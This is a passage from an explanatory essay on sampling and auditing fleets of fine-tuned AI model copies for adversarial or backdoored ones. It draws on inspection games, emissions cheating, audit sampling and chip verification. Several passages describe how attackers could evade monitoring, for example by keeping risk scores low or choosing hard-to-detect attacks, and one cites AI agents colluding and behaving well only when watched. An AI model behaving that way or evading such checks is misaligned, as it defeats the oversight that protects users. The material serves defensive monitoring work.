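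A better test can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. In the audits by Egler and colleagues, the detection rate with no false alarms rose from 0.6% with a standard benchmark to 45.3% with a set of tools that included a benchmark adapted to the suspected attack. At those rates, bounding prevalence at 0.01% would take about 5 million clean tests with the standard benchmark and about 66,000 with the set of tools. The 0.6% comes from a single detection in 160 audits, so the 5 million figure is very uncertain. The eight attacks in the audits were already known to researchers, and a new one might evade both methods.

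Another option is to examine the model itself instead of its answers. *What Lurks Within* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does this for image generators that people had fine-tuned and shared online, mostly as small adapters, to find out whether a model had learned to draw a particular celebrity or fictional character. The usual method, trying many prompts and running a classifier on the pictures, can fail if the tester does not know which words bring up the character.

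These generators start with random noise and remove it in steps. Yuan and colleagues found that the prompt has most of its influence in the early steps, so they used the later ones to measure how differently the fine-tuned model and its base model processed example images of the character. The method did not require generating any pictures. It was over 90% accurate on 320 models they trained themselves and 690 from a public sharing site, and 18 to 40 times faster than the alternatives.

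A provider has the base model and every adapter, so it could make the same kind of comparison. But Yuan and colleagues were checking for a specific character and had pictures of it, while a provider may not know what harm to look for. Nobody has shown that this method works on language models. It would also be too inaccurate to screen a whole fleet, since wrongly flagging even 5% of safe copies would raise about 500,000 false alarms.

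### How three cars exposed Volkswagen

In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, changing the test mattered much more than testing more cars would have. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tests cars on rollers in a laboratory while instruments measure the exhaust. One standard test lasts 1,874 seconds, and EPA regulations specify how fast the car must go at each moment, so manufacturers know the whole sequence in advance.

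According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the Volkswagen group sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that could recognize a test and turned the emission controls fully on only while it was running. In normal driving, the vehicles emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's *Key events* puts the number of affected vehicles worldwide at around eleven million.

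Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the problem by testing three cars. Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them on five routes in California, as reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, was generally at or below the limit but exceeded it about tenfold on a hilly route.

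Both Volkswagens also took the standard laboratory test and passed, with emissions of about half the limit or less. If thousands more had taken the same test, they would have passed too.

Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, reports that each year the EPA tested only a few dozen cars that had already gone on sale. Neither those tests nor the ones that manufacturers had to run on customers' cars revealed the problem. The EPA's sample was small, but the main weakness was the choice of test. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), the agency had relied completely on its standard tests to check manufacturers' results, so it could not detect the software.

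The EPA had increased the number of standard tests from one in 1972 to five, partly to reflect real driving better. This did not stop Volkswagen from cheating, because its software could recognize standard tests. In September 2015, a week after publicly accusing the company, the agency warned manufacturers that it might test any vehicle under conditions that could reasonably occur in normal use (Bunker, 2015, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*). The letter did not list the conditions.

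The EPA then began to vary its standard tests, add new ones, and measure emissions on the road. This helped it find illegal devices at another manufacturer, and in January 2017 it accused Fiat Chrysler of using one in Jeep and Ram diesels. Outside experts told the EPA Office of Inspector General that this varied testing was the key measure against such devices.

The comparison with AI copies is limited because Volkswagen had put the software in every car of the affected models, so testing three cars was enough. If only ten copies in 10 million are adversarial, three copies chosen at random will almost certainly all be safe. Even with a perfect test, a provider would still face the 97% chance of missing all ten.

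Volkswagen's cars broke the emissions limit during ordinary driving, so a realistic test could reveal the problem. But an adversarial copy might behave well in ordinary use for months and misbehave only when its maker wants it to. Realistic tests might therefore reveal nothing, which is a reason to examine the copy's training data and weights as well.

A suspicious result would be only the start of an investigation. The BMW exceeded the limit on one route, but Yacobucci noted that only Volkswagen was accused of using such software. In their report, Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars they tested. Volkswagen did not disclose the software to regulators until September 2015, 16 months later.

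### Some copies can do much more harm than others

The EPA said it missed the software partly because diesels made up a very small share of cars and did not seem to need special attention. A small share of cars can still produce a large share of the pollution. If 1% of cars emitted 40 times the limit and the rest emitted exactly the limit, that 1% would produce 29% of the total.

Personalized copies could differ even more. One might only help its user write birthday messages, while another could make payments for a company or change software that millions of people use. An unsafe copy of either kind adds the same amount to prevalence.

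Financial auditors face a similar difference between small and large accounts. *Monetary-unit sampling* addresses it by sampling dollars instead of accounts. According to the National Academies' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, the accountant Kenneth Stringer presented an early version, developed with Frederick Stephan of Princeton University, in 1963. Stringer wanted a method that still gave a sensible bound when the sample contained no errors, as often happens in audits.

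The auditor goes down the list of accounts, adding up their recorded values to reach a total of Y dollars. To select n dollars, the auditor picks a random starting point and then takes one dollar every Y/n dollars. The auditor examines each account that contains a selected dollar. An account with a recorded value of v therefore has a selection probability of

nv / Y

or 100% if that is greater than one.

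The National Academies' report uses five made-up accounts worth $2,000 in total. If the auditor selects four of those dollars, the interval is $500 and the probabilities are as follows.

| Recorded value | Amount by which the value is too high | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| $800 | $40 | 100% |
| $600 | $60 | 100% |
| $300 | $30 | 60% |
| $200 | $50 | 40% |
| $100 | $100 | 20% |

The $100 account is entirely false, yet the auditor is least likely to examine it. That is acceptable if the aim is to limit the total error in dollars, because the method assumes that no account is overstated by more than its recorded value, so this one can add at most $100. The method never selects an account recorded at zero, so auditors have to check such accounts separately.

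Weighting by value can also find more errors. In 55 sets of accounts receivable (money that customers owed), the median error rate was 2.4% when researchers counted accounts and 4.0% when they counted dollars, because larger accounts were more likely to contain errors. The researchers chose data with many errors, so these rates may not be typical.

A provider could use the same method by giving each copy a weight based on the harm it could do. Suppose 20,000 copies have permission to move money or change important software, and each gets a weight of 1,000. The other 9.98 million copies each get a weight of one. The total weight is about 30 million, so selecting 30,000 units of weight means taking about one in every 1,000. The sample would include all 20,000 powerful copies and about 10,000 of the others. The table compares this with an ordinary random sample, assuming a perfect test.

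| | Equal chances | Harm-weighted chances |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful copies tested | 60 | 20,000 |
| Other copies tested | 29,940 | 10,000 |
| 95% upper bound on the total weight of unsafe copies, if all tests are clean | 1,000,000 | 3,000 |
| Chance of catching at least one of ten adversarial copies, if all ten are powerful | 3% | 100% |
| Chance of catching at least one of ten adversarial copies, if none are powerful | 3% | 1% |

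If every copy is equally likely to be tested, the provider can say that at most 1,000 copies are unsafe, but all 1,000 could be powerful ones. Harm-weighted sampling rules that out with the same number of tests. But the provider can then say only that at most 3,000 of the other copies are unsafe, and is less likely to catch an adversarial copy among them.

The result depends on the weights, and no measure of a copy's potential for harm is as clear as the recorded value of an account. Three measures seem possible:

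- **Permissions** determine which actions a copy can take, such as sending email, spending money or editing files. The provider can enforce them, so they put a real limit on some kinds of damage.
- **Reach** is the number of people or systems that receive the copy's output. A copy that answers a company's customers could mislead far more people than a private assistant.
- **Usage** is the number of requests the copy handles. It is easy to record, and suits harms that add up over many conversations, such as bad medical advice.

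Of the three, permissions look the most useful against an adversary. Someone who wants a copy to steal money has to give it access to money, which raises the copy's weight. The provider could also test every copy before granting it a dangerous permission, and then it would not need to sample those copies.

None of the three measures works for dangerous information. A copy that explains how to make a weapon needs no special permissions, and its maker may be the only reader and ask only once. It would look as unimportant on all three measures as an account recorded at zero. To cover such copies, the provider has to give every copy a minimum weight, and it should not treat a low weight as evidence that a copy is harmless. Similarly, under IAASA's sampling standard, if 20% of the items in an account hold 90% of the value, an auditor may sample only those items, but the result applies only to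 that 90%.

A harm weight also differs from the risk scores in the previous section, which estimate how likely a copy is to be unsafe. A provider could multiply the two, so that it tests a copy more often if it is suspicious, powerful or both. An attacker may be able to keep the risk score low by making the copy look ordinary, but lowering the harm weight is harder because it would mean giving up a permission that the attack requires.

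### Ordinary users are a poor guide to opponents

A provider can learn from experience how often ordinary training makes copies unsafe. If the training method and users stay much the same, last year's rate is a reasonable guide to this year's, but not when somebody is deliberately making copies unsafe.

Suppose the provider tested 30,000 random copies every month for a year and found no unsafe ones. If prevalence had been constant, the 95% upper bound from those 360,000 tests would be about 80 unsafe copies. An attacker who opened 200 accounts the following month could more than triple that number, and the year's clean results would not have made such an attack less likely.

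Experience with earlier fleets can reduce the number of tests a Bayesian calculation requires, but only if the new unsafe copies arise in the same way as the old ones. Forecasts that extend a trend in the test results can also miss a rare group that the sample does not contain.

Auditing standards treat deliberate and accidental errors differently for this reason. IAASB (2025), the international standard-setter for auditors, revised its rules on fraud in July 2025. The draft Irish version, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 240 and Conforming Amendments and Consequential Amendments* (2026), states that auditors are more likely to miss a serious misstatement caused by fraud than one caused by error, and that procedures that work well for errors may not work for fraud. Error rates from past audits mostly reflect honest mistakes. A survey described by the National Academies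 found that unintentional human error was the most likely cause of recording errors.

According to the draft, fraud by managers is especially hard to detect because they can alter records and override controls. In a fleet, an employee with similar access could remove copies from the list before sampling or change the test results. No sample size protects against that, so the people who run the tests should not be able to edit the list.

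Incentives do not reliably predict cheating either. Experts told the EPA's inspectors that there had been no clear warning sign of Volkswagen's fraud, and that people had expected penalties and reputational damage to deter cheating. Volkswagen had previously failed to disclose two devices that altered the emission controls on about 25,000 cars from 1973, and regulators had acted against several other manufacturers since. Those cases showed that manufacturers sometimes broke the rules, but not which company would do so next or how.

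IAASA's draft requires audit teams to discuss how someone could commit fraud and conceal it. A provider could likewise start by asking what an attacker would want from a personalized copy and which checks the attacker would have to get past. It could also have a separate team secretly add adversarial copies to the fleet, then count how many the testers found. This would measure how well the whole process worked against that team's methods, though a real attacker might use others.

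### Random sampling still limits large attacks

A good objection to this argument is that random sampling is valid whatever caused the defects. The probability of drawing a clean sample depends on the fraction of copies that are unsafe, not on whether an accident, a software fault or an attack made them so. If the provider's list is complete and the attacker cannot influence or predict the selection, an adversarial copy is as likely to be in the sample as any other. Risk scores lack this advantage because an attacker may be able to manipulate them.

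The objection is correct for defects that the test can detect. After about 30,000 clean results from a perfect test, the provider can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.01% of the fleet is unsafe, even if adversaries have shaped some of the copies. But 0.01% of the fleet is 1,000 copies, a hundred times as many as the attacker in the first example needed. The bound also does not cover copies whose only harms are ones the test cannot trigger.

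A clean sample is also very weak evidence against a small attack. Suppose the provider thinks there is a 10% chance that an attacker has placed exactly ten adversarial copies in the fleet, and a 90% chance that there are none. After 30,000 clean results, the probability of an attack is

(0.1 × 0.97) / (0.1 × 0.97 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 9.7%

The provider has learned almost nothing about the attack, although it now has a tight bound on prevalence.

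Random sampling is better at detecting larger attacks. If the test can detect the harm, a sample of 30,000 would catch at least one of 100 adversarial copies 26% of the time, and at least one of 1,000 about 95% of the time. If an attacker corrupted a document that many users shared and made 100,000 copies unsafe, 299 tests would give a 95% chance of finding one. Random sampling can therefore make it risky to attack many copies, but it offers almost no protection against an attacker who needs only a few.

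## Choosing what to inspect when the opponent anticipates the plan

A sample that is unlikely to catch an attacker may still discourage one. If the penalty is severe, someone who expects even a 1% chance of getting caught may decide not to attack. But an attacker may also study the provider's testing plan and hide an unsafe copy where the provider tests least, so the provider has to anticipate this response when choosing its plan.

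Game theorists call this an *inspection game*. An inspector with limited resources checks whether another party, the inspectee, obeys a rule it could gain by breaking. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the subject to arms-control studies in the 1960s and surveys its later use in auditing and environmental monitoring.

Inspection games extend ordinary statistical testing, which treats the presence of a defect as a fact of nature. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, point out that a violation in these games is another person's strategic choice. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, exclude most quality control from the subject because no opponent chooses to cause a factory's defects.

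### Ticket inspectors and fare dodgers

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, illustrates the theory with ticket checks on public transport in Munich. Suppose a fare costs €3, the fine is €60, and each check costs the transport company €1. If the company never checked, passengers who cared only about money would stop paying. If it checked everyone, they would all pay and the checks would be a waste. The company would then check less, and those passengers would stop paying again.

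The only stable outcome is for both sides to act at random, which game theorists call using *mixed strategies*. A passenger has no reason to prefer paying or dodging if the company checks 5% of passengers, because the expected fine then equals the fare. The company has no reason to check more or less if one passenger in 60 dodges, because the average fine per check then equals the €1 cost. Neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone, so these rates form a *Nash equilibrium*.

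In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. The actual inspection rate was close to the model's. Avenhaus suggested that regular fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors and left before they could be checked. A provider would have the same problem if attackers could tell which copies it was about to test.

### The advantage of committing to a plan

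The company can eliminate dodging among passengers who care only about money by promising in advance to check slightly more than 5% of passengers whatever happens. Without the promise, full payment cannot last, because the company would save money by stopping the checks once everyone was paying. In this example, the company earns about €2.95 per passenger whether or not it makes the promise. Commitment is worth more to an AI provider, because each violation it prevents might have hurt someone.

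*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) studied an inspector who has a limited number of inspections to use over a longer period. The inspector's best random plan is the same whether or not the inspector commits to it. If the inspector does commit, though, the inspectee obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain, and the inspector does better. *Putting the Other Side "On Notice" Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control* found three possible equilibria in a model of arms control without commitment, none of which guaranteed compliance.

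Commitment also changes the effect of a larger penalty. Without commitment, doubling the fine to €120 halves the rate of checks, because a 2.5% chance of a €120 fine deters as much as a 5% chance of a €60 one. Dodging also falls, but only because the company keeps the fines. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) analyzes an auditor whose reward does not depend on the penalty. In that case, a larger penalty leads to fewer audits and leaves the rate of violations unchanged, a result known as the paradox of penalties.

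A provider could publish its testing rate while keeping the choice of copies secret. It would have to keep testing after months of finding nothing, when a manager looking for savings might see the tests as pointless, so an outside auditor should confirm that the tests continue. The published rate should be a minimum, so that the provider is free to test more if it discovers a new kind of attack. *Commitment versus Flexibility* examines cases in which an enforcer gains by waiting to see what an offender does.

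### How much testing deters an attacker

Suppose an attacker gains g if the provider misses an adversarial copy and loses L if the provider catches it. Doing nothing is worth zero. The provider tests the copy with probability π, and the test has sensitivity s, so the chance of catching it is πs. The attacker's expected gain is

(1 − πs)g − πsL

This is zero or less when

πs ≥ g / (g + L)

Avenhaus derives the same condition for a country deciding whether to break a treaty. The condition depends only on the ratio of the loss to the gain. If the opponent would lose 99 times as much by getting caught as it would gain by succeeding, the provider needs a 1% chance of catching each adversarial copy. In the fleet of 10 million, that takes 100,000 tests if the test is perfect, or about 178,000 if its sensitivity is 56.2%.

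| Loss if caught | Chance of catching a copy needed to deter | Perfect tests | Tests at 56.2% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 times the gain | 0.1% | 10,000 | 17,800 |
| 99 times the gain | 1% | 100,000 | 178,000 |
| 9 times the gain | 10% | 1 million | 1.8 million |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 5 million | 8.9 million |
| 2% of the gain | 98% | 9.8 million | Impossible with one test per copy |

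These numbers grow in proportion to the fleet, unlike the sample needed to bound prevalence. An attacker cares about the chance that the provider will test one particular copy. If the fleet is ten times as large and the number of tests stays the same, that chance is a tenth as large.

An attacker who needs several copies runs a larger risk of discovery. With 30,000 tests, the chance of finding one of ten adversarial copies is 3%. If one discovery would stop the attack and identify the attacker, even that chance would deter anyone who stood to lose at least 33 times what they would gain.

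False alarms weaken deterrence because honest users also risk the penalty. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) includes this effect in its condition for deterrence. Suppose the provider imposed the full penalty, a loss of 99 times the gain, for every flag, and its test had a sensitivity of 56.2% and a false positive rate of 1%. The number of tests needed would rise only from 178,000 to 181,000. But each round would punish about 1,800 innocent users, so the provider should confirm a flag before acting on it.

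### Why cheap replacement accounts destroy deterrence

The most obvious penalty is to close the attacker's account, which means little to someone who can open another. Suppose a successful attack is worth $1,000 and a new account costs $20. The deterrence condition then requires a detection rate of

1,000 / (1,000 + 20) ≈ 98%

The last row of the table shows this case. Even if the provider tested every copy, a test with 56.2% sensitivity would not stop the attacker, who could keep opening accounts until one got through. This would take an average of 2.3 accounts and cost about $46. If the provider tested only 1% of copies, the first account would nearly always work.

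To deter this attacker with a 1% detection rate, the provider would need a penalty of $99,000. No ordinary deposit comes close to that, though criminal charges or the loss of a professional license might. Verifying users' identities would help by making a ban harder to escape. The provider could also reduce the attacker's gain, for example by blocking payments from new accounts until it had tested their copies.

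Some attackers face no penalty. If someone takes over another person's account, or plants harmful text in a document that the person's copy learns from, the victim loses the account instead. The provider then has to rely on finding the copy or preventing the attack.

### Where to test when attackers can choose where to hide

In the earlier risk-score example, the 100,000 flagged copies included 800 of the 1,000 that had become unsafe by accident. An attacker who knows how the score works may be able to keep an unsafe copy from being flagged.

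Suppose the provider has 100,000 perfect tests. An attacker can put one adversarial copy in either the flagged group or the rest of the fleet, and would gain the same amount from both. Let the groups contain N₁ and N₂ copies, and let the provider test fractions r₁ and r₂ of them. With n tests in total and N copies in the fleet,

(N₁r₁ + N₂r₂) / N = n / N

The left-hand side is a weighted average of the two testing rates, so the lower rate cannot exceed n/N. The attacker will choose the group with the lower rate. The provider therefore gets the best guarantee by testing both groups at the same rate, which is 1% here. The table compares this plan with two that concentrate on the flagged copies.

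| Tests of flagged copies | Tests of other copies | Chance of catching the attacker | Accidentally unsafe copies found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% | 10 |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 0.5% | 401 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0% | 800 |

Concentrating the tests finds 80 times as many accidents, because accidents do not respond to the plan. But the attacker can anticipate the last plan and avoid it completely by scoring low. The attacker's best strategy is to hide in any copy in the fleet with equal probability, because the provider then gains nothing by favoring either group.

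A provider facing both problems can test a minimum share of all copies at random and use its remaining tests on copies with high risk scores. With 199,000 tests, for example, it could test 1% of the whole fleet and then every flagged copy it had not yet tested. It would find about 802 of the accidentally unsafe copies and have a 1% chance of catching an attacker who scored low. Spreading the same number of tests evenly across the fleet would double that chance to 2% but find only 20 of the accidentally unsafe copies.

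The deterrence condition gives the minimum rate of random testing. If the provider can run only 30,000 random tests, or 0.3% of the fleet, it will deter only attackers who would lose at least 332 times what they could gain. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) similarly recommends combining random audits with audits triggered by warning signs for AI agents that might collude, so that the agents cannot learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

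Testing both groups at the same rate is best only if the attacker gains equally from each. Suppose misusing one of the 20,000 copies that can move money or change important software is worth 100 times as much as misusing an ordinary copy. If the penalty is 99 times the ordinary gain, the provider must test about half of the powerful copies but only 1% of the others. That takes about 110,000 tests, compared with 5 million if it tested half of the whole fleet.

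An attacker may have to weaken the attack to get a low suspicion score, perhaps by training on less harmful data. The hidden copy is then worth less to the attacker, so the provider can test unflagged copies at a lower rate. A score is therefore more useful if it relies on signals that an attack cannot work without.

Attackers can choose how to hide an unsafe copy as well as where. The 56.2% sensitivity is an average over eight types of attack, and an informed attacker would pick the type that is hardest to detect. If the provider's test detected that type only 5% of the time, keeping a 1% detection rate would take 2 million tests. Varying the tests can help. If an attacker has two ways to hide a copy, and each of two tests detects only one, choosing a test at random for each copy gives 50% sensitivity to each.

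### From an opponent's goal to a sample size

Nuclear inspectors start from what an opponent would need to achieve. The IAEA manual discussed earlier sets a *goal amount*, the quantity of missing material that inspectors should be able to detect. Dividing the goal amount by the amount in each container gives the smallest number of containers that the opponent must empty and falsify the records for, which is D in the finite-fleet formula.

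In the manual's example of 12,000 containers, the goal amount is 1,500 kilograms of uranium and each container holds 20 kilograms, which gives the 75 false records and 470 tests mentioned earlier. The manual assumes the opponent will empty containers completely, since falsifying fewer of them lowers the risk of being caught.

An opponent could also take a little from many containers. Inspectors often use a quick check that detects only large losses, such as tipping a container to judge its weight. If this check misses losses below 20%, an opponent could take just under 4 kilograms from each of about 375 containers. The inspectors therefore also measure 96 containers precisely, enough for a 95% chance of including one that the opponent has tampered with.

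The manual recommends this combination because no single method covers every strategy. The quick check is suited to finding a few large thefts, and the precise measurement to finding many moderate ones. If the opponent took a tiny amount from every container, even precise measurements might not reveal the theft in any one container. Inspectors can look for this by adding up the differences between the recorded and measured amounts. *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests* studies plans that use such a total, because the total is better at detecting small falsifications spread over many items.

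In *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*, Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019) consider three instruments for checking used reactor fuel under water. Two of them form images from the light the fuel gives off.

Spreading a theft over several stores does not help the opponent. In one of the manual's examples, the opponent takes the 1,500 kilograms from three stores, and the inspectors' chances of missing each theft are 45%, 14% and 81%. The opponent succeeds only if the inspectors miss all three, and the probability of that is 4.9%.

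A provider could set a goal amount for some harms. Suppose an attacker wants to send a million fraudulent messages a day through personalized copies. The number of copies the attacker needs, and therefore the number of tests the provider needs to run, depends on the daily message limit for each copy.

| Daily limit per copy | Copies the attacker needs | Perfect tests for a 95% chance of finding one |
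|---|---|---|
| 100,000 messages | 10 | 2.6 million |
| 1,000 messages | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 messages | 100,000 | 300 |

A provider can lower the limit on messages per copy more easily than a nuclear inspector can make containers smaller. If the limit is 1,000, the attacker might use 10,000 copies that each send only 100 messages, so that a brief test is less likely to detect them. The provider could respond with about 30,000 brief tests for obvious cases and 3,000 thorough tests for subtle ones.

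This calculation assumes that copies have similar limits. The IAEA makes a similar assumption about its containers, and *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when their contents vary. If copies' limits vary, an attacker would look for the copies with the highest limits and so need fewer of them. The method also cannot help with a harm that requires only one copy, such as explaining how to make a weapon.

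### Sampling AI chips to check training rules

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) applies the same reasoning to how governments could verify that nobody is secretly training a large model in violation of agreed rules. Such a training run needs many specialized chips for weeks or months, so inspectors would have to find only one of those chips.

Under the proposal, each chip would save a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory at random times, about once every ten days. The chip's owner would keep a record of every training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check them for tampering, then ask the owner to show which run had produced each fingerprint. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that owners could not hide any from inspectors.

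The number of inspections follows from the zero-failure formula. Let v be the share of chips that a forbidden run uses. In 30 days a chip has a 95% chance of saving at least one fingerprint, so an inspected chip exposes the run with probability 0.95v. For a 90% chance of catching the run, inspectors need

n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.95v)

Shavit imagined a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. A run of about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations spread over a year would use about 105 of them. Catching the run within 30 days of its end would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021.

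Slowing a run down hardly helps it avoid detection, because it would use fewer chips but each would be at risk of inspection for longer. Smaller runs are harder to catch. For a company with 100,000 H100s, inspectors would need about 3,000 inspections a year to catch a run the size of PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, and about 24,000 to catch one the size of GPT-3, from 2020. The guarantee covers only runs that reach twice the size limit, to leave enough time for fingerprints to accumulate.

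Shavit chose the 90% target without estimating gains and losses, but under the deterrence condition it would deter even someone whose loss if caught was only a ninth of the gain. The proposal assumes a "covert adversary", who breaks a rule only if they can still appear compliant. It also assumes that inspectors know about nearly all the relevant chips and that dangerous models still require large training runs. It does not cover fine-tuning on a few consumer chips, so it would not detect someone making an adversarial adapter.

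Later work questions the assumption that training runs are large and visible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that developers could split a run across several small data centers and that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed, so inspectors might have to monitor sites with only a few hundred chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds inspections and satellite images to look for undeclared sites, but notes that training spread over thousands of consumer devices would defeat checks that focus on AI chips.

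Measuring a chip's electricity supply might reveal what it is doing without access to its memory. In tests reported in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), these measurements did not fully distinguish declared work from a hidden job running alongside it on the same chip.

Random checks have worked better on the records of a training run. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a system that reruns ten randomly chosen segments of a run to see whether the developer computed them. In theory, if the developer faked 10% of the segments, at most about 35% of such runs should pass. In practice, 31% to 49% passed, depending on the model. For the model with the highest rate, 22 of 45 runs passed, and in 21 of those the ten draws had missed every fake segment. With 30% of segments faked, 2% to 4% of runs passed, and with half faked, none did.

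*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes similar checks for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model and cannot watch it do so. If the company tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks of computation, a customer who checks ten of the 1,000 has a 65% chance of catching it. If it tampers with just one block, the chance falls to 1%.

### Where the theory may fail

A provider will rarely know what an attacker stands to gain or lose. Avenhaus and Krieger acknowledge that inspectors can often estimate these values only roughly, if at all. But in many of the games they study, the best plan against someone determined to cheat is also suitable against someone who could be deterred. This is true of the two-group game, because equal testing rates give the best guarantee whatever the attacker's gain and loss. The provider still needs those values to decide how many tests to run.

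A single inspection rate will also affect attackers differently. The IAEA faced a similar problem when its administrators wanted to treat several countries alike even though the countries had different incentives. Avenhaus and Krieger recall that the statistician Carl Bennett said the administrators were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem".

The theory assumes that attackers know the testing rate and weigh the risk sensibly. Some will not know about the tests, and others may be overconfident or willing to accept any penalty. A published rate of 1% will not deter these people, and if they attack, 99% of their copies will go untested in each round. Deterrence therefore cannot replace efforts to make attacks harder.

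The random draw must also stay secret until the provider has saved the selected copies. If attackers can predict the draw, or an employee leaks it, they can temporarily restore safe versions of the selected copies. The provider could let an outside auditor supply the random numbers after the list of copies is final, so that neither employees nor attackers know the sample in advance.

Finally, catching an unsafe copy deters attackers only if it leads to a penalty. Ordinary training can also make a copy unsafe, so an unsafe copy does not prove that its user intended harm. Suppose the provider can prove intent in only one case in five and otherwise just repairs the copy. The expected penalty for a caught attacker then falls from 99 times the attacker's gain to about 20 times, and the number of perfect tests needed for deterrence rises from 100,000 to about 481,000. Better evidence about who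 changed a copy, and how, could deter attackers as much as several hundred thousand extra tests would.

The mathematics of imperfect tests is also incomplete. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives the best audit plans for several situations, but leaves open how to handle noisy tests, a finite number of agents and more complicated penalties. A provider auditing a fleet would face all three.

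## Copies that keep changing after they are tested

A passing result applies only to the version of the copy tested. If the copy trains on its user's material that night, the provider is running a different version the next morning. Even a copy whose weights stay fixed can face new conditions. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists shifts in users' prompts and in retrieved documents among the changes that can follow deployment.

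### How long an unsafe copy stays in use

Suppose that each safe copy has a small probability *a* of becoming unsafe on any given day. Every day the provider retests a random fraction *r* of the fleet, using a test with sensitivity *s*, and repairs each unsafe copy it finds. If prevalence is *p*, about *a*(1 − *p*) of the fleet becomes unsafe each day and the provider repairs about *rsp*. Prevalence levels off when the two are equal, which gives

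p = a / (a + rs)

The provider finds any particular unsafe copy with probability *rs* per day, so the copy stays in use for an average of 1/(*rs*) days.

The table applies this to the fleet of 10 million, assuming ten copies become unsafe each day and each test takes ten minutes.

| Retests per day | Machines needed | Average days in use, perfect test | Average days in use, 56.2% sensitivity | Unsafe copies at any time, perfect test | Unsafe copies at any time, 56.2% sensitivity |
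|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | 10,000 | 17,800 | 99,000 | 175,000 |
| 10,000 | 69 | 1,000 | 1,780 | 10,000 | 17,800 |
| 100,000 | 694 | 100 | 178 | 1,000 | 1,780 |
| 1 million | 6,944 | 10 | 18 | 100 | 178 |

With 10,000 retests a day and a perfect test, an unsafe copy goes undetected for nearly three years on average, and one in 20 goes undetected for more than eight years.

Once prevalence has leveled off, the provider finds about ten unsafe copies a day in every row of the table, because repairs then balance new failures. The provider therefore can't tell from the number of finds alone how many unsafe copies remain. It has to divide that number by *rs*. If it made 10,000 retests a day and wrongly assumed that its test was perfect, it would estimate 10,000 unsafe copies when there were 17,800.

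The number of unsafe copies in a new fleet takes years to level off. If the fleet started with none, it would have about 3,100 after one year of perfect tests and 5,200 after two. The number found each day would rise throughout, and the provider might blame its training method even though the failure rate had never changed.

The model also depends on each retest having an independent chance of catching an unsafe copy. If the test always missed the same 43.8% of unsafe copies, those copies would accumulate by about 1,600 a year.

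### Noticing a sudden change

Random retesting is much better at revealing a sudden change across the fleet. Suppose that a fleet with no unsafe copies receives a faulty update that makes 0.1% of them unsafe. A day's 10,000 tests would include about ten of these copies, and the chance of including none is

0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.005%

Even at 56.2% sensitivity, the provider would catch at least one unsafe copy 99.6% of the time. It would find only a few of the 10,000 unsafe copies, but it could roll back the update for everyone.

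The change is harder to detect if the fleet already has 10,000 unsafe copies. The update would then double the average number found per day from 10 to 20, but even without the update, the provider would find 16 or more on about 5% of days. If it raised the alarm at 16, it would have a false alarm about every three weeks.

### Why repeated looks inflate error

Confidence bounds have the same problem, because the 5% error rate of an ordinary 95% bound applies to a single calculation. Suppose that prevalence is just above 0.01% and that the provider tests a new sample of 30,000 copies each month. Each sample has about a 5% chance of being clean and supporting a false bound of 0.01%. Over a year, the chance that at least one sample does so is

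1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

A provider that published only its best month would often publish a false bound.

Adding new tests to the old ones and recalculating does not help. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test is certain to get a false positive eventually.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured this problem for an AI judge that scores a product's answers. The judge scored 1,200 answers and, after every five, rescored one of 200 fixed answers that people had already graded. Li reran an ordinary test at the 5% level after each rescoring. The test wrongly reported a change in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another. A test based on betting did so in 3%.

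The graded answers also help show whether the product or the judge has changed. A change in the product cannot affect the judge's scores on fixed answers, so if those scores move, the judge has changed. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, average scores rose by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method detected the new judge in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. With only 50 graded answers and a rescoring every 20 items, it detected the new judge in 7% of runs. A provider could keep a similar set of graded answers from old copies and rescore it before concluding that a jump in flagged copies was real.

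### Wald's sequential test

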